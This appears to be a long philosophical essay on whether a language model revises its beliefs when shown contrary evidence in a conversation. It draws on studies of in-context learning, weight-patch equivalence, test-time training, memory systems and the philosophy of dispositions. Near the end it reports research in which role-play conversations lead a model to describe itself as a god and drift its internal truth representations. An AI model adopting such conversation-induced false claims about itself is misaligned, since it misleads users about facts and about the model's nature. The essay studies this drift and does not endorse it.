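Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the rest. If the model's forecast drifts as it reads the results it has generated, the company's conclusion may depend on the order in which the model fills in the patients. They ran three experiments on artificial data with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predictions did not drift over short runs of generated data, but they did over longer runs. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

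This result doesn't carry over directly to the director, because a later appointment notice replaces an earlier one, so their order matters. But a related requirement still applies, namely that a Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after looking at the evidence. On the figures above, the notice has a 0.038 chance of turning up, and it would lower the probability of A to 0.05. If the user looks for such a notice and finds none, the probability of A should rise to about 0.986. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is again 0.95. A model that became less confident in A whichever result the user reported would break this requirement, even if its answer after the notice looked sensible.

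A more favourable result comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a character saying yes or no to statements, then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. The characters included a psychopath and someone who believes that life has no meaning. With N as the number of examples, their formula is

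log odds of the character = b + γN^(1−α) + am

The first term, b, is the prior. The second is the evidence from the examples, and γ and α control how fast it builds up. The last is the effect of activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations at strength m. The coefficient a is the effect per unit of strength.

Probability is an S-shaped function of log odds. Raising the log odds from −4 to −2 raises the probability only from 0.02 to 0.12, while raising them from −1 to 1 raises it from 0.27 to 0.73. A model's behaviour can therefore seem to flip even when the evidence builds up smoothly. In the director case, the single notice moves the log odds for A from about 2.9 to −2.9, across the steep part of the curve.

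The researchers fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual behaviour. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but the formula's four adjustable numbers give it some freedom to fit the data, and it covers only two hypotheses at a time. It also discounts later examples by an amount that depends on α. If α were 0.5, the model would need four times as many examples to get twice the evidence, whereas a Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would need only twice as many. Bigelow and colleagues also note that the formula fits averages of the model's behaviour better than the raw data.

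### The same answer with different evidence behind it

A reasoner can give the right probability and still hold it too firmly or too loosely. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a probability of 0.5 that the next toss is a head. If it is, the probability of a head on the following toss rises to 0.6 in the first case but only to about 0.51 in the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is worth. "Evidence weight" is a safer name for the latter, since it is unrelated to the network's weights.

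To measure it, they gave models evidence about a coin, added new tosses and looked at how far the answer moved. Let π be the proportion of heads in the old evidence, κ the proportion in the new tosses and m the number of new tosses. They fitted

p = c + aπ + Sκ

where p is the final answer, a shows how much it still depends on the old evidence, and S shows how much it depends on the new. The evidence weight is then

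w = m(a / S)

An ideal reasoner who initially considers every coin bias equally likely and sees 64 tosses followed by 16 more has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82. Her evidence weight is 16 × 64/16, or 64, which is the number of tosses her earlier belief was based on.

The experiment covered nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion weights. Some prompts listed the 64 outcomes in order, and others gave only the numbers of heads and tails. For an ideal reasoner, the record and the summary are the same evidence. Across the nine models, however, 64 observations were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The result also depended on whether the question was how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how probable heads was on the next one. Five of the larger models show the range:

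| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

All twenty figures would be 64 for an ideal reasoner. The largest models were no closer to it than the smallest.

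Li and colleagues also compared records and summaries that had led a model to answers within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to each. In five of the six models they ran on their own machines, the two answers moved by clearly different amounts. The larger change was 1.6 to 2.5 times the smaller, and it sometimes followed the record and sometimes the summary. Three models' answers barely changed when the new outcomes continued the line of old ones, but changed much more when the same outcomes appeared on a new line under their own heading.

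Their explanation is that the models keep no running count of the evidence. Each time a model answers, it rereads the text, and how firmly it holds the answer depends on what it recovers from that reading. To test this, they stopped the later parts of Llama-3.1-8B's input from attending to the first 48 outcomes in a record of 64. The model had already processed the last sixteen outcomes with access to the earlier ones, so those sixteen could still have carried a running count. But the record kept only 0.29 of its evidence weight.

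The results changed when models reasoned before answering. Three of them wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. They then treated 64 observations as equivalent to between 58 and 67, whether they saw a summary or a record. When they miscounted, their answers followed the wrong count. Two of the three commercial models in the study, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also came near 64 for both forms, although Claude's reasoning step can't be switched off. The third, GPT-6 Sol, gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record of the same observations.

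So in-context learning can't be called Bayesian without qualification, at least when a model answers straight away. The frozen-weights argument still fails, because it depends on the claim that a system with fixed weights can't update at all, and these models did update, though often by the wrong amount. People also often update by the wrong amount. Li and colleagues cite Griffin and Tversky (1992), who found that human confidence depends more on how striking the evidence is than on how much of it there is.

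The findings do affect what we can infer from the answer "B". One conversation might contain the full notice and another a short summary of it, with the model assigning "B" a probability of 0.95 in both. If each contrary report is three times as likely when A is the director as when B is, an ideal reasoner would need three reports to favour A again. The model might need one in the first conversation and six in the second. It would have revised its answer in both, but the revision in the first would be less stable against new evidence.

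### Inference about the director or about the text

Even a perfect fit to Bayes' rule would not show what the model is inferring. Shanahan points out that a model uses the same process to complete "the first person to walk on the Moon was", where the answer is a fact about the world, and a sentence about Frodo Baggins, where the answer is true only within Tolkien's novels. In both cases, he says, the model is really being asked which words are likely to come next.

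In the director example, the model may have inferred only what kind of text it is continuing. Suppose K_A is the hypothesis that the text is of a kind that goes on to name A, and K_B the hypothesis that it is of a kind that goes on to name B. With priors of 0.95 and 0.05 and likelihoods of 0.002 and 0.722, the posterior for K_A is 0.05, as before. The arithmetic is the same whether the hypotheses are about the institute or the document, so no calculation of this sort can distinguish the two cases.

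The Bayesian studies give the doubt some support. In Xie and colleagues' work, the model infers a pattern that documents follow. In most of Bigelow and colleagues' tests, it infers what sort of character is speaking, which is also where accounts of chatbots as role-players start. Neither kind of hypothesis is about a fact like who runs an institute. Cappelen and Dever reply that text can carry facts about the world to the model, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a model could receive such a text and use it only to predict more text.

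The two kinds of inference can be compatible. In honest records, the next name depends on who holds the job, so a model can predict the name well by tracking who holds it. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher would need cases in which the facts about the director and the surface patterns of the text lead to different predictions.

Repetition is one such case. Suppose a single report makes B ten times as likely relative to A. Two independent reports of this kind should together multiply the odds by 100, but two copies of the same report should multiply them only by ten, because the second copy adds no information about the institute. A model that only picks up a pattern in the text may treat both pairs alike, since B's name appears equally often in each.

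A researcher could also leave the notice unchanged and change what the conversation reveals about its source. If an earlier message mentions that the official who signed the notice was dismissed for issuing false notices, the text is still office correspondence, but it is much weaker evidence about the director, so the answer should move back towards "A".

Li and colleagues ran a coin version of this test. They gave models a source's report of the probability of heads and said that its earlier reports had been accurate either 95 or 55 per cent of the time. If the report is 0.75 and a wrong report carries no information, an ideal reasoner predicts about 0.74 with the better source and 0.64 with the worse one. If sixteen tosses then produce only four heads, the reasoner gives the report almost no weight, even from the better source. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the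 report at the start and dropped it when the tosses contradicted it. The other five can't have been reasoning well about the source, and they may have been reasoning badly about the coin too.

Asking for the same fact in different ways gives more telling evidence. A model that has worked out a coin's bias should use it both when it continues a list of outcomes and when it states how many heads to expect. After a record of 64 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation followed the proportion of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match, but its stated estimate followed it with a slope of only 0.02. When a source stated the probability instead, the estimate followed it but the continuation didn't, with a slope of 0.01. This looks more like two separate habits of continuing text than a single belief about the coin. The gap was smaller when the question was only about the next toss.

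In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate and the continuation agreed more closely. The estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.97, and the continuation also responded to a stated probability. The doubt is therefore stronger for small models that answer immediately than for larger ones, and weaker still when a model first writes out the counts and reasons from them.

The corresponding test for the director would present the news in one form and look for its effects in others. The user might paste in a calendar entry that shows B chairing the directors' meeting, then ask for a letter, a seating plan and a direct answer. If all three change together, and change back together when the user reveals that the entry was a mistake, the pattern is hard to explain without supposing that the model keeps track of who the director is. A defender of the text reading could reply that the model has learned how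 news of an appointment affects documents of every kind. But if its expectations about text respond to everything that bears on who the director is, and to nothing else, they play the role that a belief about the director would play. On a dispositional account, the two sides would then have little left to disagree about.

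## Whether the line between weights and context can carry the distinction

For any single token that the model produces after the notice, researchers can calculate a change of weights that would have given the same result without the notice. This challenges the view that the model went on believing "A" because its weights stayed the same, since that view depends on the difference between weights and context.

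### How a notice becomes a change of weights

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network comes after attention. It processes each token separately, first multiplying the token's numbers by a matrix of weights. The context affects this network only through the numbers that arrive from attention.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, used this fact to show that a change to the matrix can stand in for the context. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to the layers of current models. Let W now stand for this one matrix rather than for all of the model's weights. For a given token, z is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix without the context, and z_C is the list that reaches it with the context. The implicit weight patch is

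ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / |z|²

Here zᵀ is z written as a row, and |z|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Since zᵀz equals |z|², the patched matrix gives

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + W(z_C − z) = Wz_C

which is the result that the original matrix gives with the context. Every row of the patch is a multiple of zᵀ, so it is a rank-1 matrix, the simplest kind of change. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is also the smallest patch that gives this result, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

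A case with two numbers per token shows the steps. Let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let z = (1, 0) and z_C = (1, 1). Then:

- the context makes a difference of z_C − z = (0, 1)
- W turns this difference into (0, 2)
- the patch has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0)
- the patched matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 2)

With the context, the original matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 2). The patched matrix produces the same output from (1, 0) without the context.

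Real layers need a further patch, because the output of attention also bypasses the feed-forward network and is added to its result. In Google's Gemma models, Goldwaser and colleagues make this patch by changing a set of numbers that scale the network's output. To patch a whole model, they first run it with the context and record each layer's output. The first layer receives the same token with or without the context, so its patch can make its output match the record. The second layer then receives the right input, so they can patch it the same way, and so on to the last layer. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, show that every position in the text has its own patch in each layer.

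Goldwaser and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 with a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They gave the prompt only to the original model. For the patched model, they calculated new patches at each token to absorb the prompt and the words written so far. With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. With less precise 16-bit numbers, they agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, because the scaling patch involves division by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the patch restored full agreement. Whenever the models disagreed, the researchers made the patched model continue from the original's token, so the test compared single steps rather than two freely written forecasts.

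### Why the equivalence proves less than it seems to

In the director case, then, some change to the weights would make the model give the same probabilities without the notice as it gives with it, including 0.05 for "A". If the developer had made that change, a defender of weight-level beliefs would presumably call it a revision. But this one answer would be the same whether the model had new weights or the old weights and a notice, so the answer can't be what makes only the first case a revision.

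This equivalence counts against treating a change of weights as special, but it is too easy to obtain to show that the model revised a belief. If a calculator multiplies its input by 3, typing 4 instead of 3 gives the same result as typing 3 and changing the multiplier to 4, but nobody thinks the calculator has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues point out that their account holds for any prompt, even in a model with the random weights it has before training. The notice about parking arrangements therefore has an implicit weight patch too, although it gives no evidence about the director. Evidence of a revision still has to come from how the model's answers vary with the notice.

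The notice also doesn't correspond to one particular change of weights. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many changes would give the same output, and that in theory a change to the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. They also caution that even if context can be rewritten as a change of weights, the model doesn't necessarily learn this way when it runs.

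Dherin and colleagues offer some evidence that the resemblance to training extends beyond a single output. They gave a small model examples of a linear function, calculated the implicit patches, and separately trained the same model's weights on the same examples. Both methods reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This suggests that reading examples can have much the same effect as training on them, at least for linear functions. Learning a linear function from examples is very different from reading a notice about an appointment.

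A patch made for one token may also not work for another, which matters if we are looking for a disposition. Take a second token in the same invented conversation, with z = (0, 1) and z_C = (1, 1). With the context, the original matrix again gives (1, 2). Without the context, the matrix with the first token's patch gives (0, 2), the same as it would without the patch. The first patch acts only on the part of an input that lies along the first token's z, and (0, 1) is at right angles to (1, 0). The second token needs its own patch, with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

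A patch that makes the model answer "B" to the user's question won't necessarily make it address a letter to B. A disposition to treat B as the director would have to apply to the letter, the welcome speech and other requests the user hasn't made yet. In the director case, the notice and the unchanged weights together cover all of these requests, and their combined effect would correspond to a different patch at every token.

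In ordinary use, the computer never makes the patch. Dherin and colleagues call it "implicit" because it belongs to an equivalent calculation that the computer doesn't carry out. Researchers need z_C to work out the patch, so they have to run the model with the notice first. The patch describes the notice's effect on one occasion, but it doesn't store the notice for later use. Someone who thinks the model revised its belief therefore shouldn't identify the new belief with the patch.

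### Making a patch that lasts

Researchers have tried to turn these temporary patches into reusable ones. For the two tokens above, adding the patches together is enough. The sum is a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and adding it to W gives both tokens the output (1, 2). But suppose the notice doesn't affect a third token, so that its z and z_C are both (1, 1). Its output should also be (1, 2), but the combined patch makes it (2, 4). A matrix with two columns can be made to fit two such inputs exactly, but usually not a third. Real matrices have thousands of columns, but a model may have to handle far more inputs than that.

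Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, therefore look for the best compromise over a sample of tokens. They choose the patch with the smallest total squared error, which is

ΔW = (Σ W(z_C − z)zᵀ)(Σ zzᵀ)⁻¹

with both sums taken over the sample. For the three tokens above, this patch gives (0.67, 1.33) for the first two and (1.33, 2.67) for the third. The first two results are a third too small and the last is a third too large.

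The researchers tried such patches on the billion-weight version of Gemma 3. With a patch made from ten examples, the model could add or multiply three single-digit numbers without an instruction in the prompt, and got every test question right. The patched model did worse at naming the capital of a country. It got 47.6 per cent right, while the original model got 79.0 per cent right with the instruction. The researchers also gave the model invented dictionaries of up to 32 entries. With the largest dictionary, the patched model looked up 91 per cent of entries correctly when the questions had the same wording as those used to make the patch, but only 42.7 per cent when the wording was different.

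Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, got a poorer result from the kind of patch Dherin and colleagues describe when they applied it as a single fixed edit. Across six tasks, such as giving antonyms and past tenses, a small model averaged about 13 per cent with the edit and 89 per cent with sixteen examples in its prompt. The researchers adjusted only the edit's layer and strength, so a more careful version might do better. *PatchKV* (2026) fits each patch more carefully, using many reference questions, and then merges it into the model. The merged patch makes up for what is lost when the software compresses the key-value cache.

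A reusable patch does change the weights, but researchers build it after the model has read the text. Its existence doesn't mean the model had a lasting disposition of this kind all along.

### Weight change without persistence, and the reverse

People who say that the pasted notice didn't really change the model may mean that its weights stayed the same or that the effect was gone the next morning. Both are true of an ordinary chatbot, and neither is true when the developer trains a new version on text that names B. But some systems change their weights only temporarily, and others keep information between conversations without changing any weights.

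| | The effect ends with the conversation | The effect carries over to new conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay the same | An ordinary prompt, such as the pasted notice | Memory files and saved summaries |
| Weights change | Test-time training with a reset, temporary adapters | Fine-tuning, context distillation |

If a memory file contains the sentence "B became director in March", the software can put that sentence back into the context window, and the model can answer "B" the next morning. This isn't strictly a full reset, because part of the earlier text has come back. Software can also replace a long conversation with a summary, and the answer then depends on what the summary includes. An accurate summary such as "The user asked about the institute's director" wouldn't help the model to answer "B".

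With a large memory, the software also has to choose which entries to supply. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), recent memory systems for conversational assistants store entries outside the model's weights and choose what to read when a question arrives, typically by searching for similar text. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cortex* that such a search can miss information that is only indirectly relevant. For example, a request for someone to give the welcome speech might not bring up an entry about an appointment made in March.

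An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the effect of the model's own weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it needs 65,536. A provider can merge an adapter into the model permanently, or keep it separate, load it for one job and then remove it. If a provider trains an adapter on the notice and loads it for a single conversation, the weights in use change, but the next conversation starts without the adapter.

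### Weights that change while the model reads

Some experimental models change part of their weights as they read. The weights that change are called fast weights, an idea that *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) traces to Schmidhuber (1992). Training a model on a text while the model is in use is called test-time training.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the last matrix of the feed-forward network in some of the model's layers as fast weights. The software processes the text in chunks, and chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best in their tests. It applies the current matrix to each chunk, then adjusts the matrix using information about which tokens followed which. When a new document begins, the matrix returns to its trained values, so nothing carries over from the previous document. On a test with inputs of 128,000 tokens, a Qwen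 model with four billion weights scored 77.0 per cent with this method and 74.8 per cent without it, after the same additional training.

The main model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on changing weights. Its attention covers only the most recent 8,000 or so tokens. After about every thousand tokens, the program trains the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers to predict the text the model has just read. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward network that doesn't change, to protect what the model learned in its original training. If such a model read the notice at the start of a very long conversation, its attention would eventually no longer reach the notice directly, and much of any remaining effect would come from the changed weights. The model would start the next text from its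 original weights.

Suppose the notice in the director case changed the model's weights, and the model addressed the letters to B, then answered "A" the next morning. If a change of weights is enough for a revised belief, this model revised its belief and the ordinary chatbot didn't, even though both gave the same answers at the same times.

A defender of weight-level beliefs could reply that fast weights aren't weights in the relevant sense. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between fast weights, which belong to one sequence of text, and slow parameters, which stay fixed while the model is in use. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that what matters is a change in the numbers by which the network multiplies its input. It relies instead on whether those numbers persist from one conversation to the next.

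In a simplified form of attention, it isn't even clear whether the information is in the weights or the context. Linear attention leaves out the softmax step, and its output can then be written in two ways:

Σ (kᵢᵀq)vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

On the left side of the equation, the model compares the query q with the key kᵢ of each earlier token and adds up the values vᵢ, scaled by the results, as if it were reading from a cache. On the right, it multiplies the query by a single matrix, as if the earlier text had changed its weights. Both give the same output. In standard attention, the softmax prevents this regrouping, so the example doesn't remove the distinction between weights and context in ordinary chatbots. But it would be strange if whether a model had revised its belief depended on which side of the equation a programmer implemented.

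### Training the notice into the model

Context distillation aims to preserve a text's effect on a model after the text is removed from the context. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the text in its context. Another copy, the student, answers the same questions without the text, and training adjusts the student's weights until its answers match the teacher's.

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also called Cortex, has the model itself write questions for which the text might be useful. For the notice, these could include a direct question about the director and a request for a letter. The student learns from the teacher's answers, and only newly added parts of its feed-forward networks change. The researchers measure success by the share of the text's benefit that survives:

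consolidation rate = (score after training − original score) / (score with the text − original score)

Both the score after training and the original score come from questions asked without the text. In one test, the researchers put fifty factual changes into a model with 14 billion weights, one after another. At the end, the consolidation rate was 88.9 per cent, and the model kept 99.8 per cent of its original performance on matters that were not meant to change. If the director case matched this average, and the model's chance of answering "B" was 0.05 without the notice and 0.95 with it, then training would raise the chance without the notice to about 0.85, so the next morning the model would usually answer "B" with no notice or memory file.

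Cortex is a research method. A chatbot that remembers something from last week probably still usually relies on saved text, as in the memory systems that *Select-TTT* describes. Research papers from October 2026 are only indirect evidence about commercial products, though, and a provider could combine several of these methods.

### What a defender of the weights should want

Suppose a user shows the notice to four systems, has each write a letter, and asks each about the director the next morning. One is an ordinary chatbot, one has a memory file, one uses test-time training with a reset, and one has the notice distilled into its weights overnight. If everything works, all four address the letter to B. The next morning, the systems with the memory file and distillation answer "B", while the ordinary chatbot and the system with test-time training go back to "A".

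Defenders of weight-level beliefs usually object that what a chatbot picks up from context doesn't last. The human member of staff still gives B's name to a caller the following week, and the chatbot doesn't. A memory file would fix this without changing any weights, and test-time training wouldn't fix it even though it changes them. So anyone persuaded by the comparison with the member of staff should care about how long the new answer lasts rather than where the computer stores the information. Whether a belief has to last that long is a separate question.

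They could still argue that the memory file doesn't count because the model consults it and it isn't part of the model. But this is a claim about what holds the belief, and they would need to defend it separately, since it doesn't follow from the file containing text rather than weights.

Another reason to prefer weights is that what a model learned in training is available whatever the user asks, while a saved note helps only if the software finds it. Many current systems do differ in this way, but neither kind of storage guarantees it. Software can put a short memory file into every conversation, and a change of weights can be narrow in its effect. In a test by Skianis and Likas, other language models edited a small model's weights directly. When the researchers changed the wording of the prompt, the accuracy of one editor's changes fell to 13 per cent, while the original model with examples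 in its prompt still reached 89 per cent. The editors did much better when they knew in advance which wordings the researchers would use. A defender who cares about availability should therefore ask how many different questions the new information affects, and a change in the weights doesn't prove that it affects many.

A defender might also distinguish the two by how many users get the new answer. If the developer trains the notice into the shared model, it affects every user, whereas a memory file usually affects only one. But an adapter can also be limited to one user, and a provider can put the same note into everyone's context window. If a belief of the model has to show up in all its conversations, then what matters is how widely the change applies, and changing the weights is only the most common way to apply it to everyone.

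## Whether the earlier belief is removed or only masked

When the user starts a new conversation the next morning, the model answers "A" again, even though it has received no new evidence for A. The old answer must have survived in some form, and an obvious explanation is that the notice masked it without removing it. If so, the model may not have met Smith's test, because a masked belief still exists.

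Philosophers have run into the same problem with ordinary objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass doesn't break when struck, but it seems to be as fragile as before, and it will break easily once unpacked.

### Finks, masks and antidotes

Many philosophers once thought that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the simple conditional analysis. By this definition, a fragile glass is one that would break if someone struck it, so the packed glass isn't fragile.

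C. B. Martin (1994) found a different kind of counterexample, which he called a fink. His electro-fink is a device that makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it never does, because the touch removes the disposition.

The packing, by contrast, leaves the glass unchanged. Mark Johnston (1992) called this masking, and Alexander Bird (1998) called whatever interferes in this way an antidote. An antidote can change a person's body so that a poison has no effect, while the poison stays the same. Bird (2004) explains in *Antidotes all the way down?* that a disposition normally produces its response through a causal basis, which is the property of the object that brings about the response, together with suitable conditions around it. A fink removes the causal basis, while an antidote removes those conditions.

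Lewis repaired the simple analysis to deal with finks. He imagined a sorcerer who will change a fragile glass's structure the moment anyone strikes it. The glass wouldn't break, but it would if it kept its structure for long enough, so it is fragile on the repaired analysis. The repair doesn't help with the packed glass, which keeps its structure and still doesn't break. Schlosser argues in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that a reformulated version can handle masks too. Lewis preferred to describe the stimulus more exactly, so that a poison is something that kills if swallowed without the antidote. He suspected that choosing between this description and talk of masking was only a matter of book-keeping.

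In the director case, the weights correspond to the structure of the glass. The notice doesn't change them, so it resembles the packing rather than a fink, and the reset resembles unpacking. If the model trains on the notice while reading it, the notice comes closer to being a fink, because the training changes part of the causal basis of "A". The match is closer still if the software also searches the news whenever someone asks about an office-holder, since the question itself then brings in the text that removes the tendency to answer "A".

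### Three accounts of what happened to "A"

If the notice masked the disposition to answer "A", the weights had that disposition throughout. Lewis's view that dispositions are intrinsic supports this account. He holds that two things that are alike in themselves have the same dispositions, whatever their surroundings. Suppose two servers hold copies of the same weights, and only one is processing a conversation that contains the notice. The copy on the other server is disposed to answer "A". If Lewis is right, the copy that has just answered "B" is also disposed to answer "A".

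This does not help anyone who says that the model still believed "A" underneath, because a disposition that survives the notice fails Smith's test. We could loosen the test so that a belief only has to stop showing itself when contrary evidence appears. But then a desire could pass as easily as a belief, since a staff member who wants A back may hide the wish once B is in charge.

On a second account, the model lost the disposition and had it again the next morning. This makes sense if the disposition belongs to the weights and the conversation together. Lewis allows absences to be part of a causal basis, and the absence of contrary text was part of what produced the answer "A". The notice ended that absence, so the disposition ceased to exist in the presence of contrary evidence, as Smith's criterion requires. Saying that the model regained it is a little misleading, because the disposition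 to answer "A" exists only in the new conversation, and the model still answers "B" if the user reopens the old one.

One could also argue that the model itself revised a belief, on the grounds that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick (2003) defends this view of dispositions. A key can lose its power to open a door when a locksmith changes the lock, though nothing has happened to the key. Likewise, a model could lose its disposition to answer "A" without any change in its weights. Seungbae Park rejects McKitrick's definition and all six of her examples, so the argument rests on a disputed premise.

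On a third account, the model only had a conditional disposition, to answer "A" unless shown otherwise. The Stanford entry attributes a similar view of the glass to Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who hold that a packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. The model's conditional disposition existed before the notice, during the conversation and after the reset, so nothing was masked or lost. But this disposition persists despite contrary evidence, so it can't be the belief that A is the director under Smith's criterion, and is closer to a policy about when to say "A".

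Bird objects to rewriting dispositions in this way. Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but not to snake venom. Suppose we define a poison as something that kills people who have taken no antidote to any poison. If someone takes dimercaprol and then dies of a cobra bite, we can't explain the death by saying that the venom is a poison in this sense, because the victim had taken an antidote. Similarly, suppose we say that a model is disposed to give its trained answers unless the context contains text that would displace any of them. If the user pastes in a notice about a new treasurer, that disposition no longer explains why the model still names A as the director.

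"A unless there is evidence against A" avoids this problem by being more specific. Bird's other objection is that nobody can list all the antidotes, and they have nothing in common except that they are antidotes. But all evidence against A bears on who the director is. A real model may, however, drop "A" after reading something irrelevant, as the earlier tests with unrelated passages suggest. The more often this happens, the less accurate the phrase "unless shown otherwise" is.

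The comparison with packing also has a weakness. Packing would protect almost any glass, whatever the glass's own properties, whereas the notice can change the answer only because the weights enable the model to process it and respond to it. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss a related problem about people who follow a rule, such as a rule of arithmetic, but sometimes make mistakes. They argue that a person's own contrary dispositions can't simply be masking a disposition to follow the rule, because some of them are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person. The model's readiness to follow notices is also permanent and part of the weights, even though the notice itself is not, so it would be odd to treat this readiness as outside interference.

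### Whether the new answer only displays a fixed disposition

A defender of weight-level beliefs could take the conditional account further. The weights give the model higher-order dispositions, which are dispositions to acquire other dispositions. For example, after a notice about B, the model becomes disposed to answer "B", and after one about C, to answer "C". The defender would say that whatever the model is disposed to do in a conversation only displays these higher-order dispositions, and that because they stay fixed, the model never revises anything.

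An electromagnet shows why this inference fails. Its soft iron core attracts filings while the current is on and largely stops when the current is off. The iron was always disposed to become magnetic inside a current-carrying coil, but the core is still magnetic while the current flows. It displays its higher-order disposition by acquiring a new one, the disposition to attract filings.

The defender's reasoning would also imply that people never change their minds. Before the staff member read the notice, she was already disposed to start naming B once she read it, and anyone who acquires a belief must already have been disposed to acquire it in those circumstances.

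One reply is that her ways of responding to evidence can change, while the model's can't. After discovering a forgery, she may become more suspicious of notices in general. But she can change her mind about the director without such a change, and a model can also become more suspicious for the rest of a conversation if the user tells it about a forgery.

A better reply is that something inside changes when a person learns something or iron becomes magnetic, whereas the model's weights stay the same. But a running model has internal states besides its weights. The notice adds to the key-value cache and changes the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. If these changes affect how the model represents the director, they could play the same role as the change inside the iron.

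### Evidence from inside a model

Bird's example of an irascible man shows why the internal changes matter. The man believes that anger is a sin, so he tries to control himself when someone provokes him. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, he stops being irascible for a while, but if he only restrains himself, he is irascible the whole time. The two cases may look the same to an observer. Similarly, a model that answers "B" might have changed how it represents the director, or it might still represent A as the director while producing the name that fits the conversation.

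Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a difference of this kind, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma 3 model. They used yes/no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and about the subject of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. They followed each question with "Yes" and then, separately, with "No", and recorded the model's activations on that word. This let them compare how the model represented the true and false answers, regardless of which it would have given.

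They then trained a simple classifier on the general questions to tell true answers from false ones. It finds a direction in the activations, a weighted combination of the numbers that tends to be high for true answers and low for false ones. To summarise how well this direction separates the answers to a set of questions, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ (φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻))

Here φ is the classifier's score for an answer, a⁺ is the true answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. For example, if the true answer scores 3 and the false one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −5. A negative total means that the direction is classifying the false answers as true.

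The researchers' first direction was unreliable. When they told the model that it was opposite day and it should give the opposite of the real answer, and added two examples, the margin on general questions became negative. The classifier might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one because training rewards chatbots for true answers. The researchers therefore trained a new classifier on data that included opposite-day versions of the questions, so that the direction would stay the same when only the required behaviour changed.

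They tested the new direction on two conversations involving role-play, which they replayed as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's own subject became negative. The percentage of correct answers changed in a similar way:

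| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The reversal appeared in the first layers where the classifier worked reliably, about a third of the way through the network, and continued through the later ones. This counts against the idea that the model computes the true answer and replaces it only in the final layers. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma took part in had much the same effect as the replayed one.

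### What the reversals are evidence of

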